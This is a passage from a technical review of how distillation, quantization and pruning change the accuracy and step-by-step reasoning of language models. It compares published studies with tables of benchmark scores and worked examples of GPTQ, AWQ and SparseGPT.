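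Mistral-7B seems to be an exception. Its answers were much weaker before distillation, and Jiang and colleagues argue that the teacher's traces gave it basic competence it lacked. But the improvement in its steps is less certain than the table suggests, because the error rate excludes steps the judge was uncertain about. These made up 14.9% of the distilled student's steps and only 0.1% of the original's. If all of them were wrong, the error rate would be about 57% both before and after distillation.

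On ARC-Challenge, step errors hardly changed. The original student already answered over 92% of the questions correctly, and Jiang and colleagues note that the explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. They therefore expect the problem mainly where a brief answer leaves much of the explanation unchecked and where the claims need specialist knowledge.

The GSM8K result complicates this account, because arithmetic steps need no specialist knowledge, yet the error rate rose by more than half. Jiang and colleagues set this result apart because the teacher's error rate, 8.8%, was higher than the original student's, so the student could have learned some of the teacher's errors. But the distilled student's error rate was higher than the teacher's too, so inherited errors may not explain all of the increase.

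Unlike in medicine, the number of wrong steps on GSM8K barely changed, from 781 to 818, while the number of correct ones fell from 10,822 to 6,415. The distilled student wrote shorter solutions with about as many mistakes in each. Another 1,125 of its steps were uncertain, compared with 80 before. The error rate rose by 3.1 points if uncertain steps are counted as correct, and by 15.9 points if they are counted as wrong. The rate of step errors therefore rose in both math and medicine, but the number of false statements per trace clearly increased only in medicine.

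### Training on traces that are wrong by design

Another way to study the steps is to make them simple enough for a program to check without a language model. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) does this for questions about a given text. One of its datasets, CoTemp QA, lists dated facts about a person and asks, for example, which other employer someone had while working for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The trace first names the relation between the two periods ("during"), then quotes the fact that answers the question, a job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The program compares both steps with stored labels.

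Bhambri and colleagues generated a correct and an incorrect trace for each training question. The incorrect trace names the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant fact, but both traces end in the right answer. A model trained on incorrect traces might therefore quote a job that ended in 1960 and still give the right answer, "History Museum of Armenia". The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on correct traces, incorrect traces and answers alone.

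On CoTemp QA, incorrect traces gave the most correct answers for both models. The other two datasets were MARCO, which contains real search queries with long passages, and bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each dataset.

| Training data | MARCO, Qwen | MARCO, Llama | bAbI, Qwen | bAbI, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 3.4 | 33.4 | 97.9 | 96.5 |
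| Correct traces | 26.3 | 33.7 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Incorrect traces | 20.3 | 28.9 | 95.2 | 86.2 |

Correct training traces gave better answers in three of these four comparisons, by 5 to 8 points, so we can't conclude that their correctness makes no difference. But in three of the four columns, a student did about as well or better with no traces. If a model can find the answer directly in the text, it hardly needs the trace, and errors in the trace can do little harm.

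Students trained only on correct traces still wrote many incorrect ones. Bhambri and colleagues counted a trace as correct if both of its steps were correct, and reported how often correct and incorrect traces came with right and wrong answers. The percentages below are calculated from their figures for the Llama student trained on correct traces.

| Dataset | Correct traces | Trace and answer both right | Right answers after a correct trace | Right answers after an incorrect trace |
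|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | 38% | 18% | 48% | 41% |
| MARCO | 19% | 1% | 5% | 40% |
| bAbI | 24% | 23% | 95% | 94% |

On bAbI, whether the trace is correct barely predicts whether the answer is. On CoTemp QA, a correct answer is slightly more likely when the trace is correct. On MARCO, it is much less likely, which may be because the questions with the easiest passages to find also have the answers that are hardest to word as the grader expects.

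The paper's headline result is that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. This figure is best understood as the share of all test questions on which both the trace and the answer were right, not as the chance that a correct trace leads to a right answer. That chance was not 28% on any dataset for either student. For Qwen it was 57% on CoTemp QA, 7% on MARCO and 96% on bAbI. The share of all questions is a poor measure of whether correct traces and right answers are connected, because it is low whenever correct traces are rare. On bAbI it was 23% for the Llama student, even though 95% of correct traces came with right answers.

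Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether people can follow the traces that work best for training. They trained larger students, with 8 billion weights, on four kinds of traces for CoTemp QA: long traces by DeepSeek-R1, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and the two-step traces generated by rule. R1's traces produced the most accurate students. A hundred people then rated the traces, 25 people for each kind, and R1's came last, averaging 3.39 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.59 for mental load. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports the same pattern and adds that readers found the rule-generated traces clearest, though those traces improved accuracy least. The ratings measure readers' impressions, and people may find a trace clear even when it is wrong.

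### From short traces to long mathematics

There were earlier signs that a trace can help a student without making sense. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained small models on multiple-choice questions with a short rationale, either before the answer or after it. They then shuffled the words of the rationales into nonsense. GPT-2, on a set of commonsense questions, scored as follows:

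| Rationale in the training data | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | – |
| Before the answer | 67.2% | 34.6% |
| After the answer | 70.9% | 69.6% |

When the rationale comes after the answer, it can help only during training, because the student answers before it would write one. Wadhwa and colleagues found that a few key words linking the question to the answer were enough to produce the benefit. When a shuffled rationale comes first, the student has to generate nonsense and then base its answer on it, and its accuracy collapses. Reasoning models write their traces before answering, so the benefit of shuffled rationales does not carry over to them.

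The audit by Jiang and colleagues and the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues show that a distilled student's answers are poor evidence of whether its steps are correct. In the audit, answers improved as the steps got worse. In the experiment, students often answered correctly even though most of their traces were incorrect. The studies complement each other because the audit's medical traces are realistic but need a fallible judge, while the experiment's two-step traces are artificial but can be checked with certainty. Neither study establishes that distillation usually damages steps. Bhambri and colleagues had no traces from before training to compare with, and the audit found little change on school science.

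This may not hold as well for long mathematics. A student model can answer a CoTemp QA question from the text itself, whatever steps it has just written. In a long calculation, later steps use the numbers from earlier ones, and the model may not be able to get the answer from the problem statement in a single step. Errors in the steps would therefore probably matter more.

Experiments with mathematical traces show that student models can learn from solutions with wrong answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 48,000 solutions from one teacher and trained some students only on those with right answers and others only on those with wrong answers. On mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. *Shape of Thought* (2025) also reports gains from traces that all end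 in wrong answers, and suggests that such traces often contain many valid steps.

That is an important difference from the incorrect traces of Bhambri and colleagues, in which both steps are wrong. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the teacher starts a long product at the second term instead of the first, then cancels the terms properly. This one error makes the answer wrong, but most of the reasoning in the trace is still sound. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies mainly to local errors of this kind.

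In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged the traces more severely. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 long solutions and on altered versions of them, and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
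| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |

Training on traces with 70% of their digits randomized still produced a little over half the gain from correct traces, but with all digits randomized the student could solve almost nothing. Shuffling the steps erased the entire gain. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters far more than the content of each step. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between correct traces and those with wrong answers, so the small differences in the table deserve some caution. The collapse with fully random digits also shows that there is a limit to how many errors the traces can contain, which the two-step experiment did not reach. A student that learns to write only nonsense numbers cannot calculate with them.

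By contrast, *EntroCoT* (2026) reports that traces with right answers but wrong steps harm the models trained on them, and that filtering them out improves accuracy over training on the full dataset. The kind of error may explain the disagreement. In a trace with one slip and a wrong answer, the steps still lead to the conclusion, while a trace that reaches the right answer through a wrong step gives the model an example of an unsupported jump.

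These experiments on long mathematical traces all score the students' answers, so they show that a student can learn to solve problems from flawed traces, but not how many flawed steps it then writes. Even strong models that are not small students sometimes reach right answers in mathematics through unsound steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models of that year on 32 questions chosen because a baseline model had reached the right answer only by unsound reasoning. Unsound reasoning produced 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates would presumably be lower on ordinary questions. A before-and-after audit of long mathematical traces, like the medical one, would be needed to tell whether distillation raises these rates.

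## How much accuracy quantization and pruning cost

Unlike distillation, quantization and pruning usually involve no further training. Their effect on accuracy ranges from no measurable loss to the loss of almost every correct answer, depending mainly on how many bits or weights remain and how hard the test is.

### Rounding a few weights by hand

The simplest method, uniform quantization, spaces the permitted values evenly between the smallest and the largest weight in a group. With b bits there are 2ᵇ permitted values and 2ᵇ − 1 steps between them, so the step size is

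s = (w_max − w_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

The program stores each weight w as a whole number q, from which it later restores an approximate weight ŵ:

q = round( (w − w_min) / s )

ŵ = w_min + s · q

A group of five weights from −0.45 to 0.60 has a range of 1.05, so the quantization step is 1.05 / 15 = 0.07 at 4 bits and 1.05 / 7 = 0.15 at 3 bits.

| Original weight | q at 4 bits | Restored | Error | q at 3 bits | Restored | Error |
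|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| −0.22 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.02 | 2 | −0.15 | +0.07 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 3 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 0.21 | 9 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 4 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| 0.60 | 15 | 0.60 | 0 | 7 | 0.60 | 0 |

The rounding error is at most half a step, and dropping from 4 bits to 3 slightly more than doubles the step. At 3 bits, the weight 0.07 rounds to zero. A single extreme weight also makes the rounding coarser for its neighbors. If the largest weight were 1.65 instead of 0.60, the step would double at both 3 and 4 bits. Programs therefore give each small group of weights its own step size. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 128.

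### How GPTQ and AWQ reduce the damage

A layer of the network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products, so an error in one weight matters only as much as it changes the sum. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used algorithms for quantizing weights, therefore run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to measure the inputs each weight usually receives.

GPTQ chooses rounded weights Ŵ that keep ŴX close to WX, where W holds the layer's original weights and X its inputs on the calibration data. It rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to make up for the error so far. Suppose the weights 0.07 and 0.21 in the table always receive equal inputs, so only their sum, 0.28, matters. Rounding each separately at 3 bits gives 0.00 + 0.15 = 0.15. GPTQ would round 0.07 to 0.00, add the missing 0.07 to the other weight, and round 0.28 to 0.30.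 The sum is then off by 0.02 instead of 0.13. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so GPTQ corrects less of the error.

AWQ protects the weights that multiply large inputs. It scales such a weight up before rounding and scales the input down by the same factor, which without rounding would leave the product unchanged. For example, multiplying the weight 0.07 by 3 gives 0.21, which rounds to 0.15 at 3 bits. With the input divided by 3, this is equivalent to a weight of 0.05, where plain rounding gave 0. The factor can't be too large, because a scaled weight that became the largest in its group would widen the rounding step for all the others.

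### Weights, activations and cached values

Quantizing activations as well as weights lets the chip multiply in low precision, but it is harder to do this accurately because activations change with every token. A few activations are also usually far larger than the rest, which makes the rounding steps larger. SmoothQuant shrinks these outliers and enlarges the matching weights to compensate. QuaRot and FlatQuant transform the activations before rounding to make the outliers less extreme.

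The model reads the cached values again for every later token, so rounding them badly can do a lot of harm. When Liu and colleagues quantized only the cache of the 7B R1 student to 4 bits with QuaRot, its average score fell from 63.3 to 6.3. With a simplified version of another algorithm, KVQuant, the score fell by 1.7 points. The smaller Qwen students add extreme constants to some of the cached values. Unlike QuaRot, KVQuant can round the values before the model adds these constants.

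### Accuracy by bit width

Liu and colleagues tested six models distilled from R1, along with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. They averaged each model's scores on MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME-120, which contains 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost under the best algorithm for each setting. In the W8A8 and W4A4 columns, the cache is also quantized to the same number of bits.

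| Model | Original score | W8A8 | W4A16 | W3A16 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B student | 48.7 | +1.0 | −1.4 | −10.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen-7B student | 63.3 | +0.9 | +0.6 | −4.5 | −10.4 |
| Qwen-14B student | 71.9 | +1.0 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen-32B student | 74.5 | +0.6 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-8B student | 59.7 | +0.8 | −1.6 | −13.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama-70B student | 74.1 | +0.4 | −2.6 | −7.2 | −3.4 |
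| QwQ-32B | 78.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 | −2.2 | −0.8 |

Liu and colleagues call a loss of up to 1 point lossless and one of 3 or more risky. By that standard, W8A8 is lossless for every model. Rounding is unlikely to have actually improved all seven, and the apparent gains probably come from chance and from picking the best of two or three algorithms after seeing the results. The choice of algorithm can matter even at 8 bits, where SmoothQuant lowered the 1.5B student's accuracy by 4.4 points.

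W4A16, which the paper describes as near-lossless, stays within 1 point for only three of the seven models. Its losses are still small compared with those from 3-bit quantization, which is risky for five of the seven. These results are for 2025 algorithms and models, and newer ones may do better.

The loss also varies by benchmark, which an average over five benchmarks doesn't show. According to Liu and colleagues, hard tasks such as AIME-120 lose up to four times as much accuracy as easy ones such as GSM8K, but some of the gaps in their results are far larger. Quantizing the 70B student's weights to 3 bits with AWQ lowered its accuracy by 16.7 points on AIME-120, 4.0 on MATH-500 and 0.6 on GSM8K. Even at 4 bits, where the average loss was a modest 2.6 points, accuracy on AIME-120 fell by 6.7 points, and a developer who tested only on GSM8K would have missed both AIME-120 losses.

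Liu and colleagues also conclude that quantization hurts models trained with reinforcement learning more than distilled ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the result depends on the quantization algorithm. With 3-bit AWQ, QwQ-32B lost 5.2 points on average and the 32B student lost 3.2. With 3-bit GPTQ, the student lost more, 4.8 points to QwQ's 2.2.

When memory is limited, the practical alternative to a quantized large model is a small model at full precision. At 3 bits per weight, the 32B student takes up about 14.5 gigabytes, roughly as much as the 7B student at 16 bits, and it scored about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. However, the 32B student is slower because it does more computation for each token.

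### How SparseGPT prunes

SparseGPT, the most common pruning algorithm in these studies, works through the network one layer at a time and looks for weights that solve

minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², with the required share of zeros in Ŵ

GPTQ has the same aim but restricts the weights differently. The size of a weight is a poor guide to whether it can be removed. A weight of 0.60 whose input is usually around 0.1 adds 0.06 to the sum, while a weight of 0.07 whose input is usually around 10 adds 0.7, so removing the larger weight does less harm. In unstructured pruning, the algorithm can remove whichever weights matter least. Under the 2:4 pattern, it must remove two weights from every group of four, even if three of them matter.

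### DeepSeek-R1 at low precision and with half its students' weights

Zhang and colleagues tested low-precision versions of DeepSeek-R1 published by the Unsloth team, and quantized and pruned R1's students themselves. Besides AIME 2024, they used three less familiar tests. In FOLIO, the model decides whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. In Temporal Sequences, it picks from four options when a person was free, given a timeline of their day. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, which the model had to remember here because it got no documents. All scores are percentages, and MuSiQue answers count only if they match exactly.

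| Model | Compression | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 73.3 | 76.4 | 99.6 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.51 bits | 76.7 | 77.8 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.73 bits | 66.7 | 78.3 | 99.6 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.58 bits | 66.7 | 75.4 | 94.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama-70B student | None | 65.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 13.3 |
| Llama-70B student | 4-bit AWQ | 63.4 | 78.5 | 99.3 | 10.7 |
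| Llama-70B student | 3-bit GPTQ | 46.7 | 71.8 | 99.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-70B student | 50% SparseGPT | 23.3 | 71.6 | 97.6 | 6.7 |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 2.51-bit version of R1 solved one more problem than the original, and the other two versions solved two fewer. Zhang and colleagues ran the R1 versions only once, and the original's score of 73.3 in this table is about two problems below DeepSeek's own average of 79.8. The AIME scores therefore don't establish whether R1 lost accuracy at 1.58 bits, although the lower score on Temporal Sequences suggests that it did.

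R1 seems to tolerate low precision much better than its students. It is far larger, and it was quantized more selectively. At the 2.51-bit setting, about 88% of the weights have that precision, while more sensitive parts keep between 4 and 32 bits. The 3-bit result for the 70B student is more reliable, since Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs and Liu and colleagues found a similar drop. 3-bit GPTQ lowered this student's score by 18.9 points on AIME 2024 in Zhang's study and by 19.2 points on AIME-120 in Liu's.

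Removing half the weights lowered accuracy on AIME even more. Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of weights that SparseGPT removed from the 70B student, running each setting once.

| Weights removed | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 13 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 14 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 6 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 6 |
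| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 0 |

After pruning removed 60% of its weights, the model solved no AIME problems but still answered almost every Temporal Sequences question correctly. Accuracy collapses at a different level of pruning on each test, and harder tests tolerate less pruning. A pruned model that performs well on an easy benchmark may therefore fail on a hard one.

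### Protecting the most important weights

If some weights matter much more than others, a developer can keep the important ones at full precision. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each weight matrix mattered for four behaviors in the trace, such as backtracking, by calculating how sensitive the model's predictions were to that matrix. In the students they examined, the up projection matrix in the final layer stood out as especially important. It holds 0.7% of the 8B Llama student's weights. Rounding only this matrix to 3 bits lowered the average score on AIME, FOLIO and Temporal Sequences from 65.2 to 48.9.

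They then quantized the whole 8B student to 3 bits with AWQ but restored that matrix and its neighbors in the final layer, about 2% of all weights, to 16 bits. The average rose from 46.0 to 52.6, recovering about a third of the loss from 3-bit quantization. The change adds only about 0.26 bits per weight on average.

The importance scores are not entirely reliable, though. The first layer's up projection ranked lowest of any up projection, yet rounding only that matrix to 3 bits lowered the average to 50.5, almost as low as rounding the highest-ranked matrix did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the unexpectedly low AIME score behind this drop to chance, but the model solved about 11 fewer of the 30 problems.

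### Calibrating on the model's own traces

GPTQ and SparseGPT preserve the network's output on the calibration data, so the choice of data determines what they preserve. Developers often calibrate on ordinary web text. But a reasoning model spends most of its time processing a long trace it wrote itself, and its activations on that trace may differ from those on web text.

In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) therefore had the original model answer the calibration problems and recorded its activations on the problems and on up to 8,192 tokens of each reasoning trace. SparseGPT then minimized the error on all of these activations. This method, called reasoning-aware compression, changes nothing else about the algorithm and needs no retraining. The table gives MATH-500 scores after SparseGPT removed half the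 weights, using a million tokens of calibration data in each case.

| Calibration data | 1.5B student | 7B student | Time for the 7B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Not pruned) | 83.2 | 93.6 | 23 min |
| Web text | 35.6 | 74.4 | 135 min |
| Mathematics problems | 49.6 | 81.2 | 116 min |
| Problems and traces | 66.4 | 90.0 | 35 min |

For the 7B student, the new calibration data recovered 15.6 of the 19.2 points lost. Mathematics problems alone accounted for 6.8 of those points, so the traces contributed somewhat more than half of the gain. At 20% or 30% pruning, the method helped the 7B student much less because it had lost little accuracy. The 1.5B student remained 17 points below its original score.

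The last column shows that pruning can make a model slower, although it is meant to make it faster. The pruned models wrote longer traces, and *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that heavily pruned reasoning models often repeat themselves and sometimes never finish.

Even with good calibration, pruning compares poorly with 4-bit quantization. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 4-bit GPTQ lowered the 7B student's MATH-500 score by 2.0 points and shrank each weight to a quarter of its original size. Pruning may save no memory. When von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the file stayed at 15 gigabytes because it still stored them as zeros, while 4-bit quantization reduced it to 5.4 gigabytes. Only the 2:4 pattern made the pruned model substantially faster.

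The same researchers found that calibrating on reasoning problems raised the pruned model's GSM8K score from 36.9 to 55 but did not significantly help quantized models. However, Liu and colleagues found that calibrating on mathematical reasoning instead of encyclopedia text improved the 1.5B student by 9.8 points under 3-bit GPTQ. The two results may be compatible, because the quantized models that did not benefit had 4-bit weights or 8-bit weights and activations, which leaves less damage for better calibration to prevent than 3-bit quantization does.

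### Whether knowledge or reasoning suffers more

Zhang and colleagues conclude that losing weights harms a model's knowledge more than its reasoning, and they advise against pruning for tasks that depend on remembered facts. Von Rad and colleagues report nearly the opposite, that compression largely preserves factual recall but degrades multi-step reasoning. After SparseGPT removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept on average 86% of its original scores on knowledge tests and 48% on reasoning tests.

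The disagreement probably comes more from the tests than from the models, though the models also differ. Zhang and colleagues draw their conclusion mainly from reasoning models with 32 and 70 billion weights, and von Rad and colleagues draw theirs from ordinary chat models with 7 or 8 billion. The table compares individual scores from both studies after SparseGPT removed half the weights. MMLU is a broad exam of academic knowledge.

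| Test | What it mainly tests | Answer format | Original | Pruned | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-70B student (Zhang and colleagues)** | | | | | |
| MuSiQue | Knowledge | Written | 13.3 | 6.7 | 50% |
| AIME 2024 | Reasoning | Written | 65.6 | 23.3 | 36% |
| FOLIO | Reasoning | 3 options | 79.8 | 71.6 | 90% |
| Temporal Sequences | Reasoning | 4 options | 99.9 | 97.6 | 98% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B (von Rad and colleagues)** | | | | | |
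| MMLU | Knowledge | 4 options | 61.4 | 48.3 | 79% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | Written | 76.8 | 36.9 | 48% |
| MATH-500 | Reasoning | Written | 30.2 | 8.4 | 28% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Reasoning | 4 options | 33.3 | 22.2 | 67% |

The compressed model kept about half its original score or less on every test that required a written answer, and at least two thirds on every multiple-choice test. Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge with written answers and used multiple choice for two of their three reasoning tests. Von Rad and colleagues tested knowledge only with multiple choice and used written answers for two of their three reasoning tests. In each study, the ability that seemed more fragile was tested mostly or entirely with written answers, the format in which this model lost more of its score.

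Guessing is part of the reason, since a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% on MMLU. If only the score above 25% is counted, the pruned model kept 64% of its MMLU performance instead of 79%. It kept none of its GPQA-Diamond performance, because its score of 22.2% is below the guessing rate. This correction narrows the gap between MMLU and GSM8K but does not close it, so reasoning may really have suffered more than knowledge in this model. Recognizing a fact among four options is also easier than recalling it, and some of the study's knowledge tests cover everyday common sense.

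The evidence that knowledge depends mainly on the number of weights is weak. Quantizing the 70B student to 3 bits with GPTQ removes no weights, yet it lowered the MuSiQue score from 13.3 to 4.7, slightly below the score after SparseGPT removed half the weights. Zhang and colleagues also note that the 32B Qwen student scores only 2.7 on MuSiQue although it reasons as well as the 70B Llama student, but the two come from different model families with different training data, which could also explain the gap. In the pruning series, the evidence that knowledge fails first rests on the step from 30% to 40%, where the model went from 14 correct MuSiQue answers out of 100 to 6 and solved two fewer AIME problems. At 50%, it had lost a larger share of its AIME score than of its MuSiQue score.

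Accuracy may also depend on which part of the network a developer removes. Von Rad and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that NVIDIA had cut to half size and then retrained by distillation. The version with half the layers kept 92% of the original model's knowledge scores and 47% of its reasoning scores, while the version with narrower layers kept 95% and 61%. A network with fewer layers does fewer successive computations for each token, which could explain why removing layers hurt reasoning more than narrowing them did.

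### Ability by ability

*ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split knowledge and reasoning into narrower abilities and tested more than 35 versions of six chat models. Broad academic knowledge usually survived better than knowledge about particular characters. The difference was modest after quantization and larger after pruning. This offers another way to reconcile the two earlier studies, since MMLU covers widely taught subjects and the facts in MuSiQue may be more obscure.

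For arithmetic, they report the following percentages of correct answers on GSM8K. Both kinds of pruning use SparseGPT to remove half of the weights in the main matrices.

| Model | Original | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ | Unstructured pruning | 2:4 pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 54.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.8 | 75.3 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 54.4 |
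| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-16B | 59.3 | 45.3 | – | 34.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 79.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.7 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 90.2 | 61.6 |

Quantization again reduces accuracy less than pruning in most cases, and the 2:4 pruning pattern, the one that speeds up the model, is by far the most harmful. The model family matters at least as much as size. Unstructured pruning lowered accuracy by 30 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by less than 6 for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

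These scores count the right number as correct even if the model does not present it in the expected form. Under strict grading, which checks only the number after a fixed marker, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.5 and its unstructured pruned version 43.7. Pruning had mainly changed how the model wrote its answers, so the strict score alone would give the false impression that it had improved the model's arithmetic.

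Ning and colleagues also compared how often models follow individual instructions with how often they satisfy every instruction in a prompt. After 2:4 pruning, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate fell from 82% to 53% on individual instructions and from 75% to 39% on whole prompts. The researchers interpret the larger relative loss on whole prompts as a failure of coordination. Some of that difference would occur even without such a failure, because missing one instruction is enough to fail a prompt. For example, if a model follows each of two instructions independently and its success rate on each falls from 80% to 50%, a relative drop of about 38%, its rate of satisfying both falls from 64% to 25%, a drop of about 61%.

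A pruned model may still be able to solve some problems, but less reliably. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Ning and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-7B. Before pruning, 70% of the programs were correct, and 86% of the problems had at least one correct program. After 2:4 pruning, 17% of the programs were correct, but 38% of the problems still had at least one correct program.

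## How the reasoning of quantized models goes wrong

A quantized model can fail by writing a wrong step, such as "4 × 6 = 26" in the baker's problem. It can also write every necessary step correctly, then keep going and end with a wrong answer or none. Both failures lower an accuracy score by the same amount. Researchers who read the traces have found both, in different models and at different precisions.

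### Locating the first wrong step

Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, studied seven Llama and Qwen chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. These are not reasoning models, and their solutions are short. The researchers quantized each model to 4-bit weights with AWQ and GPTQ, and to 8-bit weights and activations with SmoothQuant. They also fine-tuned every version to write its solution as a numbered list, so that a judge could refer to a step by its number.

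Li and colleagues then collected the problems that an original model solved and its quantized version did not. They used DeepSeek-R1 to label the first wrong step and the type of error in each failed trace, and accepted the label if at least three of four other language models agreed on both. Two human annotators settled the remaining cases and checked a random 2% of the accepted ones. Li and colleagues report that the automatic labels matched the final human judgement in 97.2% of 9,908 failures, although under this procedure the annotators can have independently examined only some of those failures.

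The error types come from research on the mistakes of human students:

- **Conceptual errors** misunderstand the problem or overlook one of its conditions.
- **Method errors** use the wrong procedure or formula, or misapply the right one.
- **Execution errors** are slips in arithmetic or algebra.
- **Reasoning errors** draw a conclusion that the earlier steps do not support.

The 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B made an execution error when asked to find the value of c for which the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 has radius 1. It correctly rewrote the equation as (x − 5)² + (y + 3)² − 34 + c = 0. The squared radius is therefore 34 − c, so c should be 33. But the model set −34 + c equal to 1 and answered 35.

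The table adds up the paper's counts for all seven models. It leaves out the 8-bit versions because the paper gives identical counts for the largest and smallest Qwen models, which is probably a copying error.

| First error in the trace | Original models | 4-bit models |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| Method | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Execution | 12.5% | 20.2% |
| Reasoning | 12.5% | 1.0% |
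| No error found | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Failures counted | 20,883 | 7,625 |

Li and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly damages procedure and calculation rather than high-level understanding. Method and execution errors became more common, but conceptual errors still make up more than 60% of the errors in both columns. The first column counts every problem the original models got wrong, while the second counts only problems that the original models solved and the quantized models failed. Those problems are easier on the whole, which alone could change the mix of errors. A fairer comparison would run each original model a second time and classify the problems it newly failed.

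Reasoning errors fall almost to zero, and method and execution errors rise by almost exactly the same amount. Li and colleagues don't believe this means that quantized models reason more soundly, because each trace is counted only once, under its first error, and reasoning errors tend to come late. If a quantized model miscalculates in step 3 and jumps to an unsupported conclusion in step 7, the table includes only the miscalculation. They found such later errors in many of the traces they read but did not count them. The table therefore shows how traces first go wrong, but not whether reasoning errors became rarer.

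The error types are also hard to tell apart. While solving 1/4 < x/7 < 1/3, a 4-bit model had to divide 28/3 by 4 and got 7 instead of 7/3. One judge called this an execution error, two called it a method error and two called it conceptual. The judges had instructions to choose a kind of method error when in doubt, which may have raised the method error count.

Li and colleagues also say that errors tend to occur early and spread to the answer. The circle problem is an exception because the first seven of the model's nine steps were right.

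### Repairing the first wrong step

If a trace is sound up to a known step, a developer can train the model on that step in particular. Li and colleagues cut each failed trace where it first went wrong and had a much larger model continue from there to the right answer. This gave them pairs of solutions to the same problem x, a right one y⁺ and the quantized model's own wrong one y⁻. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which minimizes

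L = −log σ( log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here p is the model's probability during training, p₀ is its probability before training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when training raises the probability of the right solution relative to the wrong one.

As few as 332 examples and three to five minutes on one GPU were enough to raise the seven AWQ models' average score on MATH-500 from 25.3 to 29.5, the same as the average of the original models. The smallest model benefited little, rising from 8.2 to 9.4, while its original scored 16.6.

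But these original models had also gone through the fine-tuning for numbered steps, which seems to have made some of them much worse. Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.0 on GSM8K without this fine-tuning and 75.5 with it. The plain 4-bit AWQ version scored 86.5, and the one that had gone through both this fine-tuning and the repair scored 76.4, so someone who only wants right answers would do better to use the plain 4-bit version.

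The experiment reveals more about which training examples help. The table gives MATH-500 scores averaged over two 3-billion-weight models, each quantized with AWQ and with GPTQ.

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 29.1 |
| All failures, continued from the first wrong step | 37.2 |
| Conceptual errors only, continued the same way | 34.3 |
| Execution errors only, continued the same way | 32.8 |
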